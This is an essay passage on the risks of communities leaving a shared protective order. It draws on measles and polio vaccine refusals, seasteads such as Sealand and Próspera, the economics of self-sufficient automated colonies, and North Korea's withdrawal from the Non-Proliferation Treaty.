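Vaccination has already tested how many communities a shared protection can do without. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix at random, each patient infects R₀(1 − v) others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below one:

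R₀(1 − v) < 1, which means v > 1 − 1/R₀

Common estimates of R₀ for measles range from 12 to 18, which puts the herd immunity threshold between about 92% and 94%. Vaccination coverage has to be slightly higher because the vaccine does not protect everyone who receives it. In November 2025 the director of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) called for 95% coverage with two doses "across all communities, without exception".

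A high average can hide communities that are well below it. If 50,000 unvaccinated people lived in one town in a country of ten million where everyone else was immune, national immunity would be 99.5%, but an infected visitor to the town would meet almost no one who was immune. Exit tends to produce such clusters because people who leave usually want to live with others who share their views.

Something similar happened in Gaines County, in rural West Texas. *Texas says measles outbreak that sickened 762 people is over* (Shastri, 2025) reports that the virus first spread there among close-knit Mennonite communities with low vaccination rates. The Mennonites are a Christian group related to the Amish. In the affected counties, between 77.3% and 94.6% of kindergartners were vaccinated. If 77.3% of a whole population were immune and R₀ were 15, each patient would infect about 3.4 others.

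*Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* (Crisp, Milton and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials tried to intervene in an outbreak that had reached 207 confirmed cases by the end of February 2025. Only six of the patients were known to have had any dose of the vaccine. Health workers held 33 vaccination clinics in the region but gave only about 275 doses. Many residents would not name the people they lived with or had met. Community members said they distrusted outside institutions and preferred to find their own solutions.

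Gaps in the rules made the officials' work harder. They advised schools to keep exposed children at home for 21 days unless they had proof of immunity, but the policy did not cover home-schooled children or those at unaccredited private schools. The state's vaccination register lists only people who have agreed to be in it, so officials often could not tell who was unprotected. Crisp and colleagues conclude that many cases probably went unreported.

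When the outbreak ended in August, the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Measles Outbreak* (2025) listed 762 cases, 99 hospitalizations and two deaths, both of unvaccinated children. Fox News (2025) put the number in Gaines County at 414 cases, so nearly half the patients lived elsewhere. A child who had visited the county started another outbreak in the Mexican state of Chihuahua. It had reached 13 deaths and 3,854 cases by August, about five times the Texas case count, according to Shastri.

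Measles continued to spread in both countries. Mexico had recorded 20,552 cases since February 2025, according to the Rio Times' *Mexico Measles Cases Top 20,000, 50 Dead* (2026). In November 2026 the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status after experts found that a single lineage of the virus had circulated in each country for at least a year (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026).

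One community cannot fairly be blamed for all of this. Nobody has identified the source of the Texas outbreak, and a large one in Ontario had begun about three months earlier. Vaccination rates had also been falling across the United States. According to MPR News' *U.S. and Mexico risk losing a major health victory* (2026), childhood coverage was above 97% when the country eliminated measles in 2000. High coverage elsewhere still limited the damage, since Texas has about 30 million people and had fewer than a thousand confirmed cases. Immunity across a population can survive some opting out, but some of the harm falls on people who did not opt out.

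### The polio boycott in northern Nigeria

Eradicating a disease, unlike controlling it, requires stopping it everywhere, because it can return to every country from the last place where it circulates. In 1988 governments set out to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases fell from more than 350,000 in 1988 to just under 500 in 2001, according to *Listening to the rumours*, a study of the boycott ten years on. By 2003 the virus was endemic in only six countries, down from 125 in 1988, according to *Resurgence of wild poliovirus type 1 transmission and consequences of importation* (2006).

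In Nigeria, one of the six, authorities in four northern states suspended some rounds of polio vaccination in 2003 and 2004, either statewide or in some areas. *Descriptive epidemiology of poliomyelitis cases due to wild poliovirus* traces the rumours behind the boycott to political and religious leaders, mainly in Kano, the most populous northern state. *The global poliovirus eradication initiatives in Kano state, Nigeria* describes fears that the vaccine was contaminated or caused infertility.

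Polio cases in Nigeria peaked between 2004 and 2006. *Wild poliovirus type 1 and type 3 importations* (2009) counts 20 previously polio-free countries in Africa and Asia that received the virus from Nigeria between 2002 and 2006. According to HCPLive's summary of figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the virus passed directly from Nigeria to 11 African countries, including Chad, which had 44 cases. From Chad it spread to Sudan, then to the Arabian Peninsula and Indonesia. Yemen eventually had 478 cases and Indonesia 299.

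The boycott cannot account for all of these, since the count begins in 2002 and vaccination in northern Nigeria had long been inadequate. But the boycott made the situation worse, and its effects lasted. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* reports that so much virus was circulating years later that Nigerian children under five needed eight or more doses, whereas three or four protect an infant in most of the world. Africa was certified free of wild polio 20 years after the original target date.

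The world could recover because polio spread slowly enough for other countries to vaccinate again, and because the northern states eventually resumed their campaigns. A pathogen that killed billions within months would leave no time for a second attempt. Many of the people responsible in Kano and Gaines County believed they were protecting their children, and they were not trying to hurt anyone, so screening departing groups only for malice would have let both communities leave.

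### A small risk repeated many times

A community that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still be part of a dangerous policy, if the authorities apply the same policy to many others. Let p be the chance that one community causes a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If N communities each go T years without causing one, and all the chances are independent, the probability of that happy outcome is (1 − p) multiplied by itself NT times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

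1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 100,000. A single colony would have about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a century. The authorities might accept this for the fifty thousand applicants if refusing them would be a grave injustice. But with 1,000 such colonies, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1% a year and 63% over a century. So a rule that lets any similar group leave needs a much stronger safety case than a decision about one group.

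The result depends heavily on the assumption that p never changes. If the total risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the yearly risks add up to only about 0.29 over all time, so the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 1 − e^(−0.29), or 25%. If the risk takes 50 years to halve, the chance is about 51%. But if the number of colonies doubled every 20 years while each became half as dangerous, the total risk would stay at 1% a year.

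Colonies might become safer by learning from one another's accidents, but only if the accidents are small enough to survive and outsiders hear about them. A closed community can hide its mistakes, much as families in Gaines County withheld the names of people they had met. New inventions may also add new dangers while the colonies are learning. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If most of the risk comes from new technology, a century's worth of risk might also arrive within a decade.

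The colonies' risks may not be independent either. The worst technology might turn out to be impossible, which would make all of them safe. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero everywhere or 2 in 100,000 everywhere. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a catastrophe within a century falls from 63% to 43%. Shared causes can also make a failure worse. If a thousand colonies all relied on the same AI system, one flaw might disable the safeguards in every colony.

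Defences might matter more than any of this. If the common order could contain 99 out of every 100 attempts before they became catastrophes, the 63% would fall to about 1%. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as ending once people can afford to prevent the damage. But he warns that some may be permanent, because destruction could keep its advantage over defence even after technology has matured. A few hypothetical dangers could spread between stars. An order that allowed many unwatched colonies would therefore depend on its defences working against weapons nobody had yet invented.

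### Who chooses to leave

The calculation so far treats departing communities as if they were picked at random. But people who want to do forbidden things have an extra reason to leave, so they are likely to be overrepresented among those who go.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment can deter. At exactly one in a million, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and a random group of 50,000 would probably contain none. But if such people were 400 times as likely to leave as anyone else, a breakaway community of 50,000 would contain about 20 of them, as many as wanted the uninspected laboratory in the hypothetical case. The multiplier of 400 is invented, but it illustrates how a tiny minority could become concentrated enough in one community to staff a laboratory. The twenty people in the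 hypothetical case need not be apocalyptic, since they might only want to profit from a forbidden AI.

A simple model of the choice shows what might attract them. Let G be what a defector gains from the forbidden act, C the cost of leaving and F the penalty if the authorities catch him. The chance that they do so is h at home and a away from it. If he values his options by their average result, obeying the rules at home is worth zero to him, and the alternatives are worth

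G − hF if he defects at home

G − C − aF if he leaves and defects

He prefers leaving to defecting at home when (h − a)F is greater than C, and to obeying when G is greater than C + aF. As a side effect, better policing at home gives a defector more reason to leave, because it raises h without raising a.

Suppose that G is 100, F is 200 and h is 90%. Defecting at home is worth −80, so he won't try it. A farmer who only wants a quiet life gains 50 from moving, before subtracting the cost of moving, and faces no penalty. The table shows what leaving is worth to each of them under three policies.

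| Policy | Defector | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs 30, detection away from home is 10% | 50 | 20 |
| Leaving costs 60, detection away from home is 10% | 20 | −10 |
| Leaving costs 30, detection away from home is 50% | −30 | 20 |

Under the first policy, both leave. Doubling the cost of leaving keeps the farmer at home while the defector still goes, so an exit tax could make the emigrants more dangerous on average. More inspection at the destination has the opposite effect, because it deters the defector without burdening the farmer, at least in this simple version. A real farmer might dislike visits from inspectors, and a political dissenter might dislike them enough to stay at home.

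These numbers illustrate incentives and do not measure how real emigrants behave. Some defectors may prefer to hide in a large city because applying to leave would draw attention to them. Many groups that withdraw from the world, such as the Amish, are pacifists. A colony of such people could be safer than the average town, though that might change if other people moved in.

The model also fails for the apocalyptic residual, because no penalty outweighs the gain for someone who is willing to die. Raising the chance of catching such people afterwards would not deter them. Inspectors would have to discover the preparations and stop them before they were complete, so they would need to be close enough to act and have the authority to enter.

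## Seasteads and self-governing enclaves on Earth

Of the three destinations open to the fifty thousand, the floating city is the easiest for inspectors to reach and the only one that people have already tried to build. Since the 1960s, small groups have declared platforms and reefs to be independent countries, and others have persuaded governments to exempt a piece of land from many national laws. These projects are useful evidence of how much a small group still needs from the society it has left. They are a poor guide to what a frightened government would do, because none of them threatened outsiders with catastrophe.

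### Platforms, a reef and a cabin

In the 1960s Giorgio Rosa, an engineer from Bologna, built a platform of about 400 square metres in the Adriatic, a few hundred metres outside the waters Italy then claimed. In 1968 he declared it the Republic of Rose Island, with Esperanto as its official language. It had a bar and its own stamps, but its visitors and supplies came from Rimini, 11 kilometres away. Italian police occupied it within two months, and navy divers blew it up in February 1969.

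The Republic of Minerva lasted a little longer. Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, wanted a country without taxes or welfare, and his group chose two reefs south of Fiji that the sea covers at high tide. They shipped in sand to raise part of the reefs and declared independence in January 1972. The project needed barges, foreign money and the tolerance of its neighbours, but in June Tonga claimed the reefs and sent an expedition to raise its flag there, and other Pacific governments supported the claim.

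Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast, has survived for more than half a century. Grimmelmann (2012) reconstructs its history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, partly from British government files. Roy Bates, a former army major, wanted to broadcast pop music from outside British waters because the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio. His first occupation of the platform, in the winter of 1966–67, failed because he left four men there with three days' food. A British lifeboat rescued them after 17 days.

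Bates retook the platform in April 1967, and his men drove off a rival station's boarding parties with petrol bombs. The British government planned to destroy the platform once its occupants were gone. Officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave, but he demanded £90,000. Newspapers then discovered that marines were standing by, and the government began looking for a quieter way to remove him. One official suggested taking action against Bates for keeping his 14-year-old son out of school.

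A new broadcasting law was more effective. From August 1967 it barred British citizens from taking part in broadcasts from the high seas, barred anyone in Britain from assisting them, and banned advertising on the stations. The law cut off crews, supplies and income without the use of force, and most of the pirate stations closed. Bates declared Sealand an independent principality but never broadcast from it. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform lay outside territorial waters. Britain extended those waters in 1987, and they now include Sealand, but it has let his family stay.

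In 2000 a company called HavenCo installed computers on Sealand to store material illegal elsewhere. It promised customers that no country's courts could reach their data. Grimmelmann finds that the collapse of the dot-com boom did more to cut HavenCo's network links than any government. When the business faltered, Sealand allegedly nationalised the company, which went offline in 2008.

HavenCo went to Sealand to avoid national courts, which left it with no independent court to protect it. The only law on the platform was what the Bates family chose to enforce. Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) concludes that the company took law "a bit too much for granted". Even Sealand's rulers relied on Britain, the country they had left. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help.

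Thailand ended one seasteading attempt within months. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his partner Supranee Thepdet moved into a small floating cabin just over 12 nautical miles from Phuket. They depended on boats from the mainland. In April the Thai navy accused them of threatening the country's independence, a charge that can carry the death penalty. The couple, who had lived there for only a few weeks, fled before the navy towed the cabin ashore. Ocean Builders, the company behind the cabin, later moved to Panama, where it builds floating homes near a marina under Panamanian law.

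### Who has authority over a floating city

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, much of a country's power extends beyond its territorial waters, though the founders of these projects often assumed that it ended there.

| Distance from the coast | Authority over an artificial island |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 nautical miles (territorial sea) | The coastal state has sovereignty, much as it does on land |
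| From 12 to 200 nautical miles (exclusive economic zone) | Only the coastal state may build or authorise the island, and it may apply its customs, health, safety and immigration laws there |
| More than 200 nautical miles (high seas) | States may build, but none may claim the sea as its territory |

In some places, a coastal state's rights over structures extend beyond 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) because its continental shelf does. Thailand had a good argument for controlling the cabin near Phuket if it counted as an artificial island, but the convention did not require so severe a charge. Rosa, Oliver and Bates all began their projects before the convention existed.

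Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an artificial island cannot acquire its own territorial waters, because only a naturally formed area of land that stays above water at high tide counts as an island. Statehood usually requires a territory, a population, a government and an ability to deal with other states. In 1978 a German court held that Sealand was not a state, partly because a man-made platform was not territory. Sealand's allies replied that foreign officials had recognised it by stamping its passports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* points out that the governments concerned generally say they did not intend to recognise Sealand.

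A group could settle more than 200 nautical miles from shore, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the freedom to build there to states, so the group would need a state's backing. The water there is also usually thousands of metres deep, so a city would probably have to float. If it could move, other countries might well treat it as a ship.

Every ship needs a nationality, which it takes from the state that registers it. On the high seas, only that state can normally enforce its laws on board. If a warship's officers have reasonable grounds to suspect that a vessel has no nationality, they may board it to check its documents, then search further if they remain suspicious. They may also board a ship suspected of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting (a legacy of the pirate radio stations), but not one suspected only of making weapons.

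Governments disagree about what they may do after boarding a stateless ship. The United States claims the right to apply its own law, while others think a country needs some further connection to the ship. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, an unflagged ship from North Korea, and found Scud missiles that Yemen had bought. The United States let the delivery to Yemen go ahead because it found no legal ground for seizing the missiles.

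A common order would therefore need two things that the present law of the sea doesn't provide. The first is an agreed ban on the dangerous activity itself, so that inspectors who found a forbidden laboratory could close it. The second is a way to stop cities from avoiding the ban by registering in a lenient country, since even one such country would be enough to defeat it. The order could require every state that registers floating cities to admit inspectors to them, but this would work only as long as all those states remained in the agreement.

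### Próspera and the limits of consent

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, started with the government's permission. A 2013 Honduran law allowed special zones for employment and economic development, known by their Spanish initials, ZEDE. According to Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025), the company's side of a later lawsuit, the state guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2014.

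The zone is an opt-out community with wide but incomplete powers. Próspera compares it to a municipality. The zone can make its own rules on commerce, finance, labour, the environment and occupational licensing, but a national committee has to approve them. Honduran criminal law still applies, and the zone can't create its own judicial system, although it has a private arbitration centre. Businesses in regulated industries have been able to choose to follow the rules of any of several dozen foreign countries or propose their own.

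Minicircle, an American start-up, offered an experimental gene therapy in Próspera for about $25,000. The company injected patients with a small ring of DNA carrying the gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, in the hope of slowing ageing. American regulators had not approved the treatment, and no large controlled trial had shown that it works. It could harm patients or waste their money, but the DNA does not spread from one person to another.

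A common order could tolerate this kind of exemption much more easily than one covering research on contagious pathogens. But the two kinds of work may need similar equipment and staff, so somebody would have to check that a clinic licensed for the exempt work was not also doing pathogen research. Próspera's biotechnology business is still growing. In July 2026 it agreed to work with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

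By then Próspera had lost its legal basis. A new government had campaigned against the zones, and in 2022 Congress repealed the law behind them. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the whole framework unconstitutional. Próspera warned that the ruling increased the risk of expropriation, violence and damage to property. Critics had long complained that the zone served its investors more than Honduras. One was the economist Paul Romer, whose proposal for "charter cities" had helped to inspire such zones. In Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare*, he compares Próspera to a gated community.

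Próspera has responded by waiting for a friendlier government while pursuing international arbitration, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional*. It requested arbitration in December 2022, according to *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras*, a case document from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Próspera is claiming about $10.7 billion, roughly two-thirds of Honduras's annual budget. If Honduras loses, it will have no right of appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*.

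Conservatives returned to power after the November 2025 election, as Próspera had hoped. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that President Nasry Asfura signed the ICSID convention in March, reversing his predecessor's withdrawal. Membership resumed on 16 August, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). But in late September, Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) still described the zones as legally void.

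The company has continued to act as though it had public authority. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported that the company was consolidating its hold on territory in Roatán despite the court's ruling. In September, the company swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Quintero's *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers responded with a criminal complaint accusing two men of treason and usurping public functions. The lawyers also announced that the arbitrators would visit Roatán in October to inspect the investments. Próspera replied by proposing talks with the government, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

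Próspera's experience suggests that a host's permission is valuable but insecure, and that an outside tribunal can make withdrawing that permission expensive. This helps a community whose host breaks its word, but it could also make a dangerous exemption hard to end. Suppose an order promised a colony 50 years without changes to its laboratory rules, and ten years later somebody invented a cheap way to make a pathogen. The order might have to choose between tolerating the danger and paying an enormous sum. It would do better to promise stability in matters such as tax and property, and keep the right to tighten the few rules that prevent catastrophes.

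### Freedom cities and Nevis

In 2023 Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land in the United States. By early 2025 a coalition linked to Próspera was lobbying his administration and drafting legislation. *WIRED* reported that the backers wanted anti-ageing trials, new nuclear reactors and construction to go ahead without prior approval from federal regulators. Congress had not authorised any such city by the end of 2025.

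The backers' biotechnology proposals are more specific than anything they have said about AI. AI companies may not need to move to a special city if they can get an exemption where they are. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers apply for temporary waivers from federal rules wherever they operate. A common order would have to monitor exemptions both inside and outside special cities, because a laboratory in an ordinary town is no safer than one in a special city.

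On the Caribbean island of Nevis, a technology investor wants to turn 12% of the land into a private city called Destiny, with its own courts, security force and rules and a permanent tax exemption. El Imparcial's *Un inversionista tecnológico de 47 años quiere convertir el 12% de una* (2026) reports that the plan frightens many of the island's roughly 13,000 inhabitants, despite a promise of $250 million for the economy. A community this rich could eventually have more influence over a small host than the host has over it. If the common order relied on Nevis to inspect Destiny, the inspectors might work for a government too dependent on Destiny to risk offending it.

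### How states used dependence

All these communities depended on outsiders, but that dependence was decisive only in some cases. Hunger ended Bates's first occupation, the broadcasting law cut the pirate stations off from advertisers, and HavenCo could not operate without network links that ran through other countries. Italy, Tonga and Thailand used or threatened force, and would probably have prevailed even if their opponents had grown their own food.

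Dependence mattered most when a government preferred to avoid violence. Storming Sealand might have killed a teenager with the world's press watching, whereas prosecuting advertisers in London was safe and cheap. Modern governments have more such methods, including stopping fuel deliveries to a community, telling banks to refuse its payments, and withdrawing the licences of companies that connect it to the internet. Most suppliers have staff and property in some country, so they would usually lose more by disobeying that country's government than by giving up one small customer.

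Sealand is the best evidence against the claim that exits last only when a state allows them, because Britain never recognised it or invited it to stay. But on its own reading of the law, Britain could have removed the family occupying it at any time since 1987, and has chosen not to. Sealand probably survived because it stopped doing anything that mattered much to the government, so a colony with a forbidden laboratory could not expect the same indifference.

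### The best case for exit

The experiments that Nozick hoped exit would allow can also benefit the people who stay behind. Britain's pirate stations broke the law and lost, but they showed how many people wanted pop music. In September 1967, weeks after the new law took effect, the BBC launched Radio 1 and hired many of the pirates' presenters. Voice alone had not persuaded the BBC to create such a station. Similarly, a zone that approved a useful treatment ten years before anyone else could save lives far beyond its borders.

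Supporters of seasteading, the movement to settle the ocean, add that governments face little competition because starting a new one is so difficult. If homes floated, families who disliked their city could detach them and join another, without an authority like UniGov to guarantee their exit. But the city's leaders might control the tugs, the fuel or the digital keys to the moorings, and a family that left would still need somewhere to go.

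Hillis, the founder of a network of communities called Cabin, offers a more modest version in *Functional local & network sovereignties*, which argues that groups can govern much of their own lives without territory or recognition. Cheap solar panels, batteries, satellite internet and modular housing have made it easier to live off the grid, and Cabin's members built their own water, sewage and electricity systems in a part of Texas with no municipal regulations. Groups can also hold shared money on blockchains, digital ledgers that no single bank or government controls.

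Hillis expects such groups to keep relying on states for diplomacy and defence, and thinks most of the autonomy people want does not conflict with what states want. That seems right for housing, schools and food, and it suggests most of the fifty thousand could have what they want as an opt-out community. If a government decided to isolate them, blockchains would help less than Hillis implies, because someone would still have to deliver whatever they bought.

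Another argument for these communities is political. Praxis Nation describes wealthy Americans acquiring residency or passports abroad as making early "soft exits" from governments they don't trust. If AI concentrated power in a few hands, ordinary people might need the same option. If the common order became tyrannical, a community it could not starve into submission might be one of the few remaining checks on it. An objection to leaving the order in control of food and fuel is that it might use that control against peaceful critics.

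Independence protects defectors as well as dissenters. Hillis expects new groups to benefit at first from being too small for the state to notice, especially if they use tools that keep their communications private. This obscurity is harmless when neighbours are planting an unauthorised garden, but a political order trying to find one dangerous laboratory could not accept it.

### If machines could supply a colony

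Every community so far has needed outsiders because a few thousand people can't make everything that modern life requires. AI-run industry might change this. Software could replace engineers and managers, and robots could mine, farm, build and repair. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry grows faster and faster for a sustained period.

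*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that fully automated factories using present-day physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and suggests that microscopic machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. These estimates are theoretical and based partly on manufacturing costs and on how fast living things reproduce. At one doubling a year, industry would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. It might grow more slowly in a colony that lacked ores, land or energy, since the estimates assume access to everything a large economy produces.

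A colony could become hard to starve of supplies before it could make every part itself. A 1980 NASA study described a lunar factory that would make most of its own parts by weight but import some difficult ones, such as electronics. Suppose a floating city has 100,000 tonnes of machinery, must import 5% of it by weight, and replaces everything every ten years. It would need 500 tonnes of imported parts a year for maintenance, so a stockpile of 5,000 tonnes, which one cargo ship could carry, would last a decade.

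But if the city wants to double its industry, it needs 5,000 tonnes of imported parts for the new machinery alone. Growing a thousandfold would take about 5 million tonnes. An embargo could therefore keep a colony from becoming an industrial power long after it could no longer starve the colony out, unless the colony learned to make the remaining parts itself.

Growth on that scale would also take time. A colony of 50,000 would hold one in 160,000 of the world's eight billion people. If it began with the world average of industry per person and doubled its industry every year, it would take just over 17 years to match the rest of the world's total, assuming that total didn't grow. If the rest of the world grew at the same rate, the colony would never catch up. Outsiders would probably see its mines, power plants and waste heat long before the 17 years were over.

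A laboratory that could make a pathogen is harder to control in this way because it doesn't need to grow. Its equipment might fit into a few rooms, and its owners could bring years' worth of spare parts. Abundant AI could also help them get more out of this equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when equipment is scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments. They are discussing research in general, but someone designing a weapon would have the same advantage.

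Training a forbidden AI falls between these cases. It currently takes a great many advanced chips, which would be among the hardest things for a small colony to make, so controlling chip exports might work for a time. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability was falling by about two-thirds every year. If that continued for five years, the colony would need only about 1/243 as many chips to train the same model, provided that it learned of the new methods or discovered them itself. A limit on chips that was safe when the colonists left might therefore become dangerous several years later.

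Self-sufficiency would thus remove the common order's mildest ways of stopping a dangerous colony. The order could still send ships or drones, and its own industry would have built more of them. But an authority that can cut off fuel can apply pressure gradually and restore supplies if it was wrong. If its only option is to storm the city, it may wait too long for fear of killing innocent people, or attack on weak evidence. It would have more options before the colonists left, when it could inspect their machinery and refuse to supply some of it.

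## The right to withdraw from an agreement

Governments often agree on the terms of leaving an agreement before anyone wants to leave it. Most arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The best known is Article X of the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). North Korea, the only country to have left the treaty, invoked the clause in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

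### How North Korea left

Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article X allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice describing those events, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

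This bargain lets a country come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules. Reactors produce plutonium, and a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel is legal as long as inspectors can visit it. A member can therefore build much of what a weapon requires and then give notice that it is withdrawing.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors. The reactors never arrived. North Korea did not bring an inspection agreement into force until 1992. By then it had started up a small reactor at Yongbyon that was well suited to making plutonium, and had built most of a separation plant. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993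 it gave notice of withdrawal. It cited American and South Korean military exercises and accused the inspectors of bias.

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The following year it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor, and American officials considered bombing Yongbyon. In October 1994 the two countries made a deal instead. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant and let inspectors monitor the freeze, in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors, which the suppliers never finished.

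The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had supplied North Korea with centrifuges while the country was still in the treaty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had used all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

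Other governments disputed this arithmetic but never settled the matter. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the treaty's members issued no statement on the withdrawal. The Council took no formal action. North Korea announced later that year that it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods, and it tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. It never did, and by 2017 it had carried out five more tests.

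The plutonium for North Korea's first bomb very probably came from fuel it had used in its reactor while it was a member of the treaty. Inspectors had kept the rods under seal for years, but the treaty gave them no right to remove the rods. A longer notice period would probably not have helped, since 45 months passed between the withdrawal and the test. Other governments had time to act but could not agree on what to do. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb.

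### Why negotiators include exit clauses

Fewer governments might sign a treaty that nobody may leave. In his 2005 article *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments cannot foresee how an agreement will turn out, so more of them will join, and they will promise more, if they can leave when it turns out badly.

A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose that joining is worth 10 to a government if all goes well, but that there is a 20% chance that circumstances change and membership costs it 100. Staying out is worth zero. If the government could never leave, joining would be worth

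0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

so it would refuse. If it could leave at a cost of 5, joining would be worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

The government would still join if leaving meant a loss of up to 40. Negotiators can therefore attach some conditions to exit without losing members. In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau treat the details of withdrawal clauses, such as notice periods, as choices that negotiators fit to the problem the treaty has to solve. On that view, a treaty whose members could gain a lot by defecting should have stricter withdrawal terms than one that sets postal rates.

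The NPT's history fits the insurance argument. In 1968 several governments were unwilling to bind themselves forever, so the original text guaranteed the treaty for only 25 years, after which a conference would decide its future. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Nearly every country has joined, and only one has left in more than half a century, even though the treaty has an exit clause.

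Whether one party's withdrawal is tolerable depends on the weapon involved. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but other countries could still deter its use. Deterrence would not work against someone willing to die from a pathogen they released.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

After North Korea left the treaty, diplomats and lawyers looked for ways to keep the right to withdraw while making it less useful to countries that wanted a bomb. One weakness was that the standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as a country belongs to the treaty. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections, proposed that the Security Council require any country caught breaking its agreement to accept a new one that would stay in force even if the country left the treaty.

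Another proposal would have required a country that left to return or dismantle equipment it had imported for peaceful purposes. Since 1978, American law has required nuclear supply agreements to include a right to demand equipment back, and in 2009 the Security Council encouraged other exporters to do the same in Resolution 1887. The Council also promised to take up any future notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

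Exporters were free to ignore the Council's encouragement. The treaty's 2010 review conference recorded similar ideas as the views of many members but adopted no new rule. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Many countries without nuclear weapons saw the proposals as an attempt to restrict a sovereign right, made partly by nuclear powers that had not kept their promise to pursue disarmament.

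Amending Article X would be even harder. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. A country that planned to leave could decline to ratify it.

Return clauses would have done little about North Korea, which built its reactor largely by itself and bought its centrifuges from smugglers. They would work better against a country that depended on legitimate suppliers. If inspections had continued after withdrawal, inspectors could have monitored the fuel rods, though North Korea could have expelled those inspectors too.

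### Iran stays in and keeps inspectors out

In late November 2026 Iran was still a member of the treaty, but inspectors could visit very little of its nuclear programme. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to key sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them. More strikes followed in the war that began in February 2026. By November the Bushehr power station was the only facility inspectors could enter, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera report.

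Iran's foreign ministry maintains that the country has not suspended its commitments and that the attacks have made normal inspections impossible. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator quoted in the same report, says officials fear that the United States and Israel could use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group offers a compatible explanation. He sees the visits to Bushehr as a small concession that keeps diplomacy alive while Iran retains its leverage over the underground sites.

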